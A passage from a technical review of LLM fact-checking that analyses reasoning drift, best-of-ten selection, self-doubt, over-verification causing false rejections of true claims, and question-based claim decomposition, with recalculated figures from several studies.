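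Llama-3.1 8B gained 9.1 points with the adaptive version, and GPT-4o-mini gained 3.7. Three attempts produced much of Llama's gain, raising its score to 50.6.

Some percentages in the paper's summary do not match the table. The summary reports an 18.8% improvement over a single attempt for the adaptive version, but a rise from 44.8 to 53.9 is 20.3%. The thesis confirms that the 18.8% belongs to the ordinary best-of-ten method. On ClaimDecomp, a set of 200 political claims with several parts, the paper reports a gain of 21.27% over a single attempt, but Llama's macro-F1 rose by 17.7%. The 21.27% matches Llama's gain over majority voting on a different measure, which weights each label by how common it is.

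### Why a majority vote barely helped

A majority vote works when right answers agree and wrong ones are scattered, but drift seems to lead attempts to the same wrong answer. On the 1956 platform claim, nine of the ten attempts ended in "conflicting", so the majority vote was also "conflicting". Only the scorer picked the one attempt that answered "true".

Suppose each attempt at some claim has a 30% chance of being right, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong label. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least six of ten are right is about 5%, so voting does worse than a single attempt. The chance that at least one is right is

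1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

A good scorer could pick out that one attempt. The gap in the table between the vote and a perfect choice (46.2 against 72.9 for Llama) shows how often the right verdict was present but outnumbered. Some of those verdicts will have been lucky guesses.

### The cost to true claims

With GPT-4o-mini, F1 on true claims fell from 40.7 to 36.2 under the adaptive method and to 26.3 when the scorer chose the answer to every claim. In the printed examples, drift leads the model to misjudge true claims, so a remedy for drift ought to help most with those. The loss is not visible in the macro-F1 because the scores for false and conflicting claims rose.

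The scorer seems to be responsible for part of this. The adaptive version, which used it on fewer claims, had an F1 on true claims ten points higher than the full version. One possible reason is that most QuanTemp claims are false, so a scorer that never receives the evidence could do well in training by preferring attempts that answer "false". According to the thesis, the scorer was also trained only on Llama's reasoning, which may differ from GPT-4o-mini's. But even a perfect choice among the ten attempts would have raised GPT-4o-mini's score on true claims only to 45.3, which suggests that for many of these claims no attempt reached the right verdict.

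Not every score fell. Llama's F1 on true QuanTemp claims rose by almost eleven points, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 42.1 to 49.2 on ClaimDecomp. F1 combines two kinds of error, so the table does not show whether GPT-4o-mini rejected more true claims or wrongly accepted more of the other claims as true.

### Better selection or less drift?

The thesis gives some idea of where the gains came from. Chungkham read 40 cases in which the scorer's choice was right and the majority vote was wrong. In 21 of them, the chosen attempt contained better reasoning, such as correct handling of numbers. Only 10 showed less of what Chungkham calls "contextual overthinking", meaning that the chosen attempt was more lenient about small mismatches. The thesis uses the remittance claim as an example of better reasoning, while the later paper uses it as the main example of drift. Nobody made a matching count of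 cases where the scorer replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

Selecting for leniency is also questionable. In the attempt that the scorer chose for the remittance claim, the model accepted the claim without converting the dollars and mentioned "minor variations in the wording and units". The same answer would have been wrong if the dollar figure had come to 300 billion shillings. Chungkham concedes that such leniency is subjective, but defends it on the 1956 claim because it produces the fact-checkers' label.

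A scorer could instead look for the specific mistake. Smink built a system that extracts each number from a trace, checks what the trace applies it to, and removes traces with an important scoping error before choosing among the rest. The improvements were modest, and were largest when the system was combined with a scorer for overall correctness. All such methods also multiply the compute needed for a verdict. Prakash (2026) notes in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* that the usual procedure uses the same amount of compute on every claim, even when a stable answer appears early.

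### Doubt that leaves the answer alone

Drift involves a model doubting something it had right, and the better measurements of such doubt come from mathematics. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, define self-doubt as spending many tokens rechecking an answer that is already correct. They used a separate language model to classify the traces of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The classifier found self-doubt in 5.9% of traces on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and in 62% on the harder MATH-500.

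In mathematics, most of that self-doubt is verbose overthinking that doesn't make the answer wrong. The model got 92.4% of the MATH-500 problems right, so even if every wrong answer came from a self-doubting trace, about 54 of every 62 such traces would still have ended correctly.

Peng and colleagues suspect that models doubt themselves because they defer too much to the user and hesitate to challenge the question. They added an instruction to check first whether the question is missing any information, say so if it is, and otherwise "answer it with the minimum number of tokens required". Self-doubt fell to 38.2% on MATH-500 but rose from 5.9% to 17.2% on GSM8K, perhaps because the instruction itself requires a check.

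Accuracy did not rise most where self-doubt fell most. The largest gain in accuracy, from 72.9% to 89.6%, came on GSM8K-Zero, a set of very easy questions. Self-doubt fell by only 3.4 points there, so the gain probably has some other cause. On MATH-500, self-doubt fell by 23.8 points and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The instruction could also backfire in claim verification, because a model told to look for missing or ambiguous information may find some in a claim that the evidence supports.

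Models also sometimes reject correct answers that they are given. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three reasoning models correct solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The models often disregarded the solutions, kept reasoning and ended with wrong answers. This is closer to drift than rechecking is, because the model already had the right answer. But the solution came from outside, and a model may trust its own reading of a document more than a solution it is given.

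### Putting errors and doubts into a trace

If a passing doubt could overturn correct reasoning, editing a model's trace should easily derail it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open-weight reasoning models. They started from traces that had led to correct answers on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, made one of seven changes there, and had the model finish it eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a correct step written by another model.

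The models usually recovered, and in most conditions at least five of the eight runs still ended with the right answer for nearly every problem. Early changes were more harmful than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

Doubt seems to have helped the models reach correct answers. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share jumped after a change to the trace and returned to normal within about five sentences, and it was slightly higher in traces that ended correctly. Paraphrasing a trace removed much of its hedging. Doubt fell to about 7% of sentences, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The loss of doubt may not be the only cause of that drop, because paraphrasing also shortened the traces of seven models and more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces.

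For drift, the most relevant change is the correct step from another model, because the reasoning was sound and any doubt about it was misplaced. One model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", gave the reason and carried on. On the logic problems, the researchers also added the word "Wait" after each change. After a correct step, this moved the share of problems that the models solved in most runs by between −0.04 and +0.57 percentage points on average, so a prompt to reconsider did not by itself make these models give up a correct answer. After the start of an unrelated line of reasoning, it raised that share by up to 20.5 points.

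Models also recovered from planted errors in Zhou and colleagues' test. But both studies used problems with definite answers, and von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model had already solved. Models may find it harder to settle whether a source from 1928 undermines a claim about 1956.

Models of the kind that produced the drift examples recover less reliably. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions, some of them altered, to school arithmetic problems and asked the models to complete them. They used 100 problems for each type of alteration. The figures are percentages of correct answers with the original and the altered solution.

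| Alteration | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1 8B | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 98 → 73 | 96 → 61 | 96.4 → 78.4 |
| Correct quantity in another unit | 97 → 77 | 87 → 80 | 94.8 → 86.2 |
| False remark beside a correct equation | 97 → 99 | 90 → 73 | 96.4 → 93.5 |
| Irrelevant extra sentences | 100 → 96 | 89 → 89 | 97.8 → 97.4 |

The change of unit resembles the remittance example, since only the form of the quantity differs. A partial solution might give 14,400 seconds where the original had 240 minutes. In one case GPT-4o-mini carried the seconds through to its answer, although the question asked for minutes. This is nearly the reverse of drift, because the model gave a mismatch too little weight rather than too much. It may also be unfair to count some of these errors against the models, since many of the questions did not specify a unit.

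Each false remark attributes a wrong result to the problem's author but leaves the correct equation in place. In a problem about daily squats, the partial solution had already reached the right answer, 45, before the remark that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, then reinterpreted the whole question instead of adopting the false sum. It treated the daily increase as itself growing, and answered 60. The model abandoned a correct reading because of a mismatch it could have ignored. Such remarks lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 17 points, the largest drop of any model, while the scores of most of the larger models barely fell.

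None of these experiments planted a doubt about a document, but the remittance claim could be used to do so. Once a model has matched the shilling figure, researchers could add "Wait, the second source gives a different amount" to its trace and let it continue. The second source would give $3,718 million in one version, which agrees with the claim, and $2,700 million in another, which does not. A model that can resolve the doubt should keep its verdict in the first version and reconsider it in the second. If it changes its verdict equally often in both, it is reacting to the doubt rather than the evidence.

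## How repeated checking makes a model reject true claims

A single unfounded doubt can produce a false rejection, and each further check gives a model another chance to raise one. Suppose a model tests the claim about the Harwick closure by checking separately who closed the bridge, which bridge it was, whether it really closed and on what date. It rejects the claim if any check fails. If each of *k* independent checks wrongly fails a true claim with probability *a*, the claim survives only when all of them pass:

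P(false rejection) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

If each check fails a true claim 3% of the time (*a* = 3%), the chance of a false rejection is 11.5% with four checks and 30.6% with twelve. Keeping that chance below 5% with twelve checks would require *a* to be no more than about 0.43%.

Rejecting a claim when one part fails a check matches how WiCE labels claims, so the rule would be right for a model that never misjudged a part. False rejections come from errors in the individual checks, because wrongly failing one part is enough to make the model reject the whole claim.

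### What the extra checks gain

The same checks also catch more false claims. Suppose each one catches a false claim 20% of the time, again independently.

| Checks | True claims rejected | False claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 20.0% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 59.0% | 73.8% |
| 12 | 30.6% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| 30 | 59.9% | 99.9% | 70.0% |

Balanced accuracy improves up to twelve checks, although by then the model rejects nearly a third of true claims. At thirty checks, balanced accuracy is lower than at twelve because the model has hardly any more false claims left to catch and wrongly rejects more true ones.

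The table overstates the benefit of repeated checking because it assumes that every check can find the falsehood. If a claim has one wrong detail, often only the check on that detail can find it. Suppose that check catches the error 80% of the time, and each of eleven other checks wrongly flags a correct detail 3% of the time. The model then rejects the false claim with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.97¹¹, or 85.7%. The eleven other checks add less than six percentage points, all from wrongly flagging correct details. The model still cannot skip them, because it does not know in advance which detail is wrong.

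Checks by one model on one document are also unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes the publication date for the event date may fail the claim on the date, the weekday and the order of events because of that one confusion. With twelve checks, the false rejection rate would be 3% if they always erred together and 36% if no two ever erred on the same claim, so the formula's 30.6% is near the top of the possible range. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that when a single flagged error is enough to reject, an extra run can add a rejection but never remove one. This holds whether or not the checks are independent.

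Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested repeated checking on 300 solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5-mini either read each proof once or checked it up to seven times, starting with the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected it if any check reported an error. Repeated checking raised the share of correct proofs it rejected from 7.7% to 14.3%, and the share of flawed proofs it caught from about 68% to 84%. Seven independent checks that each wrongly rejected 7.7% of correct proofs would together have rejected 43% of them. The observed rate was much lower, probably because the checks went wrong on some of the same proofs and because a quarter of a proof contains less to object to than the whole.

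Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's and found that ten identified critical flaws the human graders had missed, six concerned minor slips and four were nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Repeated checking does less harm with a model whose objections are usually sound than with one that often raises baseless objections.

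### Over-verification in judging news

Researchers use "over-verification" in two ways. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) names it as a main cause of wasted effort on simple questions, where reasoning took five to twenty times as long with no substantial gain in accuracy. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the term means checking that changes the verdict, which is the meaning used here.

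Their models label news articles as real or fake. The models receive only the article, so they judge it from memory and by how plausible it seems. Calling a real article fake resembles a false rejection, but these models have no document in which to check a doubtful figure.

A model writes a rationale before giving its verdict, typically in more than ten steps. One step might consider the source, and another a statistic. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more steps than ordinary instruction-following models and called more articles fake. They suggest that if any one step concludes that the article is fake, the model tends to adopt that verdict.

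The table compares gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with Qwen3-235B, an instruction-following model, when both had to reason step by step. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores and the number of articles in each class.

| Test set | Fake articles caught: gpt-oss-120b | Fake articles caught: Qwen3-235B | Real articles accepted: gpt-oss-120b | Real articles accepted: Qwen3-235B |
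|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 86% | 50% | 30% | 76% |
| PolitiFact++ | 86% | 62% | 43% | 95% |
| MultiDis | 93% | 93% | 56% | 84% |
| EU-Disinfo | 69% | 73% | 63% | 79% |

On GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, gpt-oss-120b was clearly stricter. On MultiDis and EU-Disinfo, it rejected more real articles without catching more fake ones, so it was less accurate there, and extra strictness cannot be the whole explanation. Not all reasoning models are strict, either. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 88% of the real articles on GossipCop++ and caught only 45% of the fakes.

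In one example, a real article reported severe coral bleaching and quoted the head of the US government's reef-monitoring programme. gpt-oss-120b found the quotations plausible but objected that a figure of 99.7% "seems extreme", that the phrase "very very severe" was informal, and that one sentence mixed topics oddly. It concluded that the article was probably fake. Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote about half as much, accepted it as real.

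The example fits the proposed mechanism, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of checks within one model. gpt-oss-120b differs from Qwen3-235B in knowledge and training as well as in rationale length. A better test would have the same model judge the same articles with four prescribed checks and then with twelve.

### What each step contributes

To find out which steps matter, Wang and colleagues remove one step from a rationale and measure how far a model's confidence in the verdict changes. The contribution of a step is

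Δ = log P(verdict | article, all steps) − log P(verdict | article, all steps but this one).

If the model gives the verdict a probability of 90% with the full rationale, and removing a step lowers that to 80%, Δ is about +0.12 and the step supports the verdict. If removing the step instead raises the probability to 95%, Δ is about −0.05 and the step works against the verdict.

In rationales that ended in the right verdict, 42.85% of steps on average had a negative contribution. Most contributions were close to zero, so this share doesn't show that much of the checking was harmful. If a step makes no real difference, small fluctuations in the probability will make its contribution negative about half the time. Rationales that ended in the wrong verdict had almost the same share of negative steps, 41.55%, so the share barely distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

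A negative step can still be useful. A careful reader of the coral article would notice that 99.7% is a startling figure, and then accept the article on other grounds. Noticing the figure is sensible, even though removing that step would raise confidence in the right verdict. The method can also undervalue useful steps. If two steps make the same decisive point, removing either one changes little, so both appear to contribute nothing.

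The measurements show how each step in rationales written by larger models affects Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, when it reads them. They don't show how the larger models reached their verdicts. Nearly half of gpt-oss-120b's rationales consisted entirely of steps with negative contributions, but this finding also needs caution because a small Qwen model may respond poorly to text in another model's style.

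Wang and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of steps that could support the verdict alone. Two steps were enough in only about 2.8% of correct rationales, and up to four were enough in about 12.9%. As printed, their criterion requires the log probability from the selected steps to be at least 0.99 times that from the full rationale. This is stricter than it looks because the logarithms are negative, so the selected steps must produce slightly more confidence than the full rationale, for instance 90.1% against 90%.

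### Training a model to check less

The remedy, called LonsRex, is to train small models on rationales with fewer idle steps.

1. Three Qwen models each write a rationale for about 316,000 claims whose labels are known.
2. The researchers discard rationales with a wrong verdict, and any that are cut off, garbled or repetitive.
3. They score the rest by how necessary and sufficient the steps are.
4. They train a smaller model on about 200,000 high-scoring rationales.

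A rationale scores well for necessity if its steps contribute a lot on average and few have a negative contribution. It loses points if its three strongest steps account for nearly all of the contribution, because the others are then unnecessary. A further score groups the steps by what they examine, such as the source or the scientific content, and is meant to reward kinds of check that are useful across many rationales. As printed, its formula gives every kind of check a negative value, so a rationale scores higher by covering fewer of them. That would discourage over-verification, but it contradicts the stated aim of favouring rationales with more useful checks.

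The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct when asked for a verdict directly, when told to reason step by step, and after the training. The percentages are again calculated from the published scores.

| Test set | Fake caught: direct | Fake caught: step by step | Fake caught: trained | Real accepted: direct | Real accepted: step by step | Real accepted: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
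| GossipCop++ | 52% | 84% | 60% | 66% | 31% | 76% |
| PolitiFact++ | 66% | 92% | 71% | 84% | 61% | 95% |
| MultiDis | 40% | 99% | 95% | 85% | 45% | 91% |
| EU-Disinfo | 42% | 95% | 81% | 81% | 48% | 87% |

Step-by-step reasoning made this model far stricter on every test set and increased its average output from 268 tokens to 1,155. This is stronger evidence for over-verification than the comparison between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, because the model stayed the same. After training, its output averaged 677 tokens. Its acceptance rate for real articles was 34 to 47 percentage points higher than with step-by-step reasoning, and its detection rate for fakes was 4 to 24 points lower.

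The training also made an overly lenient model stricter. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct caught 10% of the fakes on GossipCop++ and accepted 97% of the real articles when it reasoned step by step. After training on the same kind of data, it caught 70% of the fakes and accepted 67% of the real articles. The rationales probably taught both models to distinguish real articles from fake ones, which an instruction to check less could not do.

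It is harder to tell how much selecting the steps helped. On GossipCop++, the 4-billion-parameter model was 68.0% accurate with the 200,000 selected rationales and 63.9% with all 598,000 that had the right verdict. Its best accuracy with about 200,000 rationales from a single Qwen model was 65.6%. A random sample of 200,000 from all three Qwen models would have been a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues don't report results by class for these alternatives, so it is unclear whether the selection caused the drop in false rejections.

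The trained model correctly called the coral article real, but it placed the events in 2016 and 2017, although the article compares the bleaching with a record set in 2017. It then confirmed the statistics as accurate for those years. A model that checks fewer things can reach the right verdict by approving details it has misunderstood, and doing the same with a false article would lead it to accept that article as real.

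### Errors when the evidence is supplied

Models are often too strict even when they have the evidence. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on scientific claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. Models were less accurate on supported claims than on ordinary unsupported ones in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was widest on charts, where GPT-5.4 judged 92.5% of unsupported claims correctly but only 55.9% of supported ones.

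Reasoning does not seem to be the cause. The reasoning model o4-mini accepted more of the supported claims than the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets (for example, 86.1% against 71.3% on clinical trials). It also rejected more of the unsupported claims. The two models differ in other ways, but if reasoning models generally tended to reject claims, o4-mini would have scored lower on the supported ones.

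Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, give another reason to doubt such a tendency. They had five models check 500 claims from scientific papers against passages from the same papers, so every claim should have been supported. o4-mini accepted 82% to 90%, depending on how the system searched for passages, while the other models accepted 74% to 87%. Some rejections will have been reasonable, because the search did not always find the right passage.

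Models make the opposite error, accepting a false claim, more often when the falsehood is harder to spot. Liu and colleagues also wrote claims that match the evidence in their main statement but misstate a relationship between several facts. Every model accepted more of these than of the ordinary unsupported claims. On charts, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 87.8% on the ordinary unsupported claims to 63.4% on these. Liu and colleagues conclude that models tend to check only the most conspicuous part of a claim. Such a model needs to check more, or at least check the right part. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind made it more likely to reject claims in general but no better at combining facts.

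The most common type of error also depends on the subject of the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their small verifier's most common error on scientific claims was overcautiousness. On mathematical claims, overcautiousness accounted for 25.0% of its errors, behind arithmetic mistakes at 43.2%.

Recent models can also be too lenient when given evidence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) collected judgements on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the claims incorrect in 76.6% of its answers without any evidence, but in at most 48.0% when given the study or selected passages from it. In one set-up, it called the false claims correct 48.8% of the time.

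GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B also rejected fewer of the claims when given evidence than when not, though the gap was smaller under the more detailed of two prompts. The drop may be partly because a misrepresented study usually contains something that seems to support the claim. The models' training data may also have included fact-checkers' reviews of these claims, which would raise their scores through memorization. Ghafoor and colleagues included no true claims, so their results cannot distinguish a model that detects misrepresentation from one that rejects everything. A judge can also abstain rather than accept or reject a claim, as every judge in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) did on some claims with a decisive label.

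### Whether reasoning makes models stricter

The most direct claim that repeated checking makes models reject true statements comes from *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), a study of truth-bias, the tendency to believe a statement whether or not it is true. The researchers asked models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest, were lying. Reasoning models judged 59.3% of the reviews truthful on average, compared with 71.0% for their non-reasoning counterparts. The researchers suggest that working in steps interrupts a model's habit of believing what it reads.

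The average hides a disagreement between the three pairs of models.

| Company | Reasoning model | Judged truthful | Non-reasoning model | Judged truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 54.5% | GPT-4.1 | 90.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.8% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 78.7% | V3 | 55.3% |

The closest of the three comparisons is between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, and there the reasoning model, R1, was more trusting. o4-mini, which the averages leave out, was even more trusting and caught only 7% of the dishonest reviews under a neutral prompt. High reasoning effort does not prevent a model from accepting a falsehood in mathematics either. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted the premises of deliberately contradictory problems in 36% of cases.

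Comparing a model's direct verdicts with its verdicts after step-by-step reasoning is more informative, and the news experiments allow this for several models besides Qwen3-4B. These are the results on GossipCop++, calculated as before.

| Model | Fake articles caught | Real articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 52% → 84% | 66% → 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% → 46% | 86% → 79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% → 29% | 68% → 98% |
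| Qwen3-235B | 69% → 50% | 61% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% → 35% | 89% → 95% |

Llama-3.1-70B became much more lenient as its output grew from 191 tokens to 938, about the same proportional increase as Qwen3-4B's. Reasoning therefore makes some models stricter in some settings, but not in general. The multiple-check formula applies only when a model treats each failed check as decisive. A model that weighs its checks against each other, or looks mainly for reasons to accept a claim, can write just as many steps and accept more claims. Qwen3-32B, the model that rejected the WiCE claim over its publication date, accepted fewer real articles when it reasoned step by step but also caught slightly fewer fakes, so it became less accurate rather than stricter.

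## Splitting the claim into questions before judging it

A model that chooses its own checks may focus on details irrelevant to the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro therefore give the model a list of questions based on the claim to consider alongside the evidence. On WiCE and BioNLI, this raised balanced accuracy with every model and set of instructions they tried. But most of the gain came from fewer false acceptances, whereas the publication-date error is a false rejection.

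### From a claim to a list of questions

Their main example is the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. The method has three steps.

1. A language model splits the claim into questions, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?"
2. The model rewrites each question so that it takes no unverified fact for granted. The question above presupposes that there was an Oscar in 1928 and that a Bollywood film won it. The rewritten version asks whether there was an Oscar that year, then whether any Bollywood film won it, and only then which film it was.
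3. A reasoning model receives the claim, the evidence and the questions, and gives a verdict. Nobody has answered the questions at this point. They serve as a guide to what the model should look for.

The first Oscar ceremony took place in 1929, so a model that answers the first rewritten question correctly can stop there. (The 1929 ceremony honoured films from 1927 and 1928, which complicates even that question.) The claim is false whether or not the model notices the problem with the year, so the example illustrates a gap in the reasoning rather than a wrong verdict.

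In two BioNLI examples that Roy Dipta and Ferraro print in full, the second step expanded three questions to twelve and five to twenty. The final lists included all the original questions alongside the rewritten ones, so the presuppositions remained. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand how often the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

To test whether the questions covered the whole claim, Qwen3-32B compared them with WiCE's own subclaims. It rated coverage at 89% of subclaims for o4-mini's questions and 87% for QwQ-32B's. WiCE claims have about three subclaims each, so if the gaps fell at random, o4-mini's questions would cover every part of only about 70% of claims (0.89³). The model that judges the claim still sees the full text, so it can notice a part that no question mentions, but it has to do so without help from the questions.

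### How questions might keep a date in its place

For the claim that Harwick Council closed the footbridge on 14 March 2023, the questions might be whether the council closed the bridge and, if so, on what date. The second question is about the date of the closure, and no question is about whether the article's own date matches the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro explain their WiCE example, which Qwen3-32B judged correctly once it had the questions, in a similar way. They write that the questions filter out irrelevant information.

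A model asked for the date of the closure could still answer "15 March", since the question includes no explanation of how the two dates differ. The questions also don't necessarily shorten the reasoning. In one of the printed traces, the model goes through the evidence, answers twelve questions and then goes over the main points again. Roy Dipta and Ferraro don't report how long the traces were or what the model would have answered partway through. Their scores measure overall accuracy, so they cannot show whether the questions reduced harmful overthinking.

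A long list of questions also gives the model more opportunities to find fault. In the printed failure, the model rejected a supported claim that a genetic disorder makes patients release too much of a hormone because the mutation is active in the pituitary gland. Several of the model's twenty questions were about the mutation and where it is active, and it objected that the document does not give the location.

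Roy Dipta and Ferraro attribute the error to questions the model skipped. It did skip at least ten, but its objection came from questions it had considered. The objection is also reasonable, because BioNLI treats the conclusion of a real abstract as supported by the rest of the abstract, and scientists sometimes conclude more than their reported results establish.

### Which errors became rarer

The table gives the number of errors on WiCE's 111 supported and 247 unsupported claims, calculated from the published accuracies and rounded. SG1 and SG2 are the instructions Roy Dipta and Ferraro wrote, and MiniCheck is the set they adapted. "Plain" questions have been through only the first step.

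| Model and instructions | False rejections: no questions | Plain | Rewritten | False acceptances: no questions | Plain | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SG1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 63 | 63 |
| o4-mini, SG2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 82 | 64 | 64 |
| o4-mini, MiniCheck | 19 | 16 | 15 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| QwQ-32B, SG1 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 111 | 73 | 76 |
| QwQ-32B, SG2 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 83 | 64 | 68 |
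| QwQ-32B, MiniCheck | 19 | 19 | 19 | 52 | 48 | 45 |

The paper's table of datasets swaps these two WiCE totals, and apparently the BioNLI totals too. QwQ-32B scored 87.04% on supported claims in both of its runs with SG1 and the rewritten questions. That score equals 967 out of 1,111, but no whole number out of 3,962 gives the same percentage.

With QwQ-32B and SG1, the rewritten questions doubled the false rejections from about 9 to 18, while false acceptances fell from about 111 to 76. Accuracy therefore fell by 8.4 points on supported claims and rose by 14.4 on unsupported ones:

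change in balanced accuracy = ½ × (−8.4 + 14.4) = +3.0 points.

This counts as an improvement, although the model made the type of error in the publication-date example twice as often.

Only o4-mini with the MiniCheck instructions made noticeably fewer false rejections, 15 instead of 19, but its false acceptances rose from 37 to 42. A difference of four claims in 111 could easily be due to chance.

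Rewriting the questions to remove presuppositions did not reliably help on WiCE. Balanced accuracy was lower with the rewritten questions than with the plain ones in four of the six rows. With QwQ-32B and SG1, the rewriting slightly increased both types of error. Roy Dipta and Ferraro write that removing presuppositions "consistently improves performance", but on WiCE this is true only when compared with using no questions.

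For Qwen3-32B, the model in the date example, they report scores only on BioNLI and FEVER. The next table compares error rates with no questions and with the rewritten questions.

| Model and instructions | BioNLI: false rejections | BioNLI: false acceptances | FEVER: false rejections | FEVER: false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, SG1 | 10.1% → 12.5% | 46.9% → 35.2% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 3.8% → 3.6% |
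| Qwen3-32B, SG2 | 10.4% → 9.6% | 41.5% → 36.8% | 5.5% → 6.1% | 3.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, MiniCheck | 19.9% → 18.9% | 27.5% → 26.0% | 6.0% → 6.8% | 3.2% → 3.2% |
| QwQ-32B, SG1 | 6.1% → 13.0% | 49.2% → 31.6% | 4.6% → 5.7% | 4.1% → 3.7% |
| QwQ-32B, SG2 | 8.5% → 9.9% | 44.0% → 37.0% | 5.3% → 5.8% | 3.6% → 3.4% |
| QwQ-32B, MiniCheck | 15.1% → 13.6% | 29.8% → 29.8% | 5.8% → 5.9% | 3.4% → 3.3% |

On BioNLI, Qwen3-32B made slightly fewer false rejections under two sets of instructions and more under the third. False acceptances again changed more than false rejections.

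On FEVER, the questions left balanced accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.4 points, and false rejections rose in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Roy Dipta and Ferraro point out that FEVER's claims average eight words and leave little to split. One example is "Hearts is a musical composition by Minogue". The models also scored above 95% without questions, so they had little room to improve. Even so, a method that stops models from overcomplicating simple claims should not increase false rejections on claims this simple.

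### The wording of the instructions

Changing the instructions affected strictness about as much as adding questions did. Without any questions, QwQ-32B made 9 false rejections and 111 false acceptances on WiCE with SG1, compared with 19 false rejections and 52 false acceptances with the MiniCheck instructions. Switching instructions added 10 false rejections, about as many as adding the rewritten questions to SG1 did, and removed 59 false acceptances, compared with 35 for the questions.

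The SG1 and SG2 instructions tell the model to judge whether the evidence "would likely support" the claim, while MiniCheck requires the document to support everything in the claim. SG1, unlike SG2, also tells the model to use its "previous knowledge" when the evidence lacks relevant information. That could explain why QwQ-32B accepted more unsupported claims with SG1. Roy Dipta and Ferraro find the gap between SG1 and SG2 surprising because they describe the two as basically the same text with some sections reorganised.

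Adding questions made the results depend less on the instructions, as measured by the gap in balanced accuracy (in percentage points) between the best and worst of the three sets.

| Model and dataset | No questions | Plain questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, WiCE | 4.9 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| QwQ-32B, WiCE | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioNLI | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| QwQ-32B, BioNLI | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

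The gap narrowed in every case, most of all with the plain questions. The error counts suggest this is because the questions made the models stricter under SG1, which makes them lenient, but left them about as strict or slightly more lenient under the MiniCheck instructions, which make them strict. If this pattern holds more widely, questions would reduce false rejections mainly for a model whose instructions had made it too strict.

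### Writing out the answers first

Since the model may skip questions, a language model could answer them all before the judge gives its verdict. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried this with o4-mini on their sample of 300 BioNLI claims, comparing runs with and without the answers for both plain and rewritten questions under each set of instructions. Adding the answers lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in five of the six comparisons and raised it by 0.3 points in the other.

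They suspect that mistakes in the answers carried over into the verdicts. In the Harwick case, an answer giving 15 March as the date the council closed the bridge would present a confusion about dates as fact. The judge could check the answer against the document, but it might instead accept the answer and reject the claim.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they split claims into subclaims instead of questions (*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*). They tested Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. People had labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. The model then had to decide whether the whole rumour was true or false.

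The table gives macro-F1 over the two verdicts, in per cent. The model scored 56.4 when given the original claim and all the evidence, but no subclaims.

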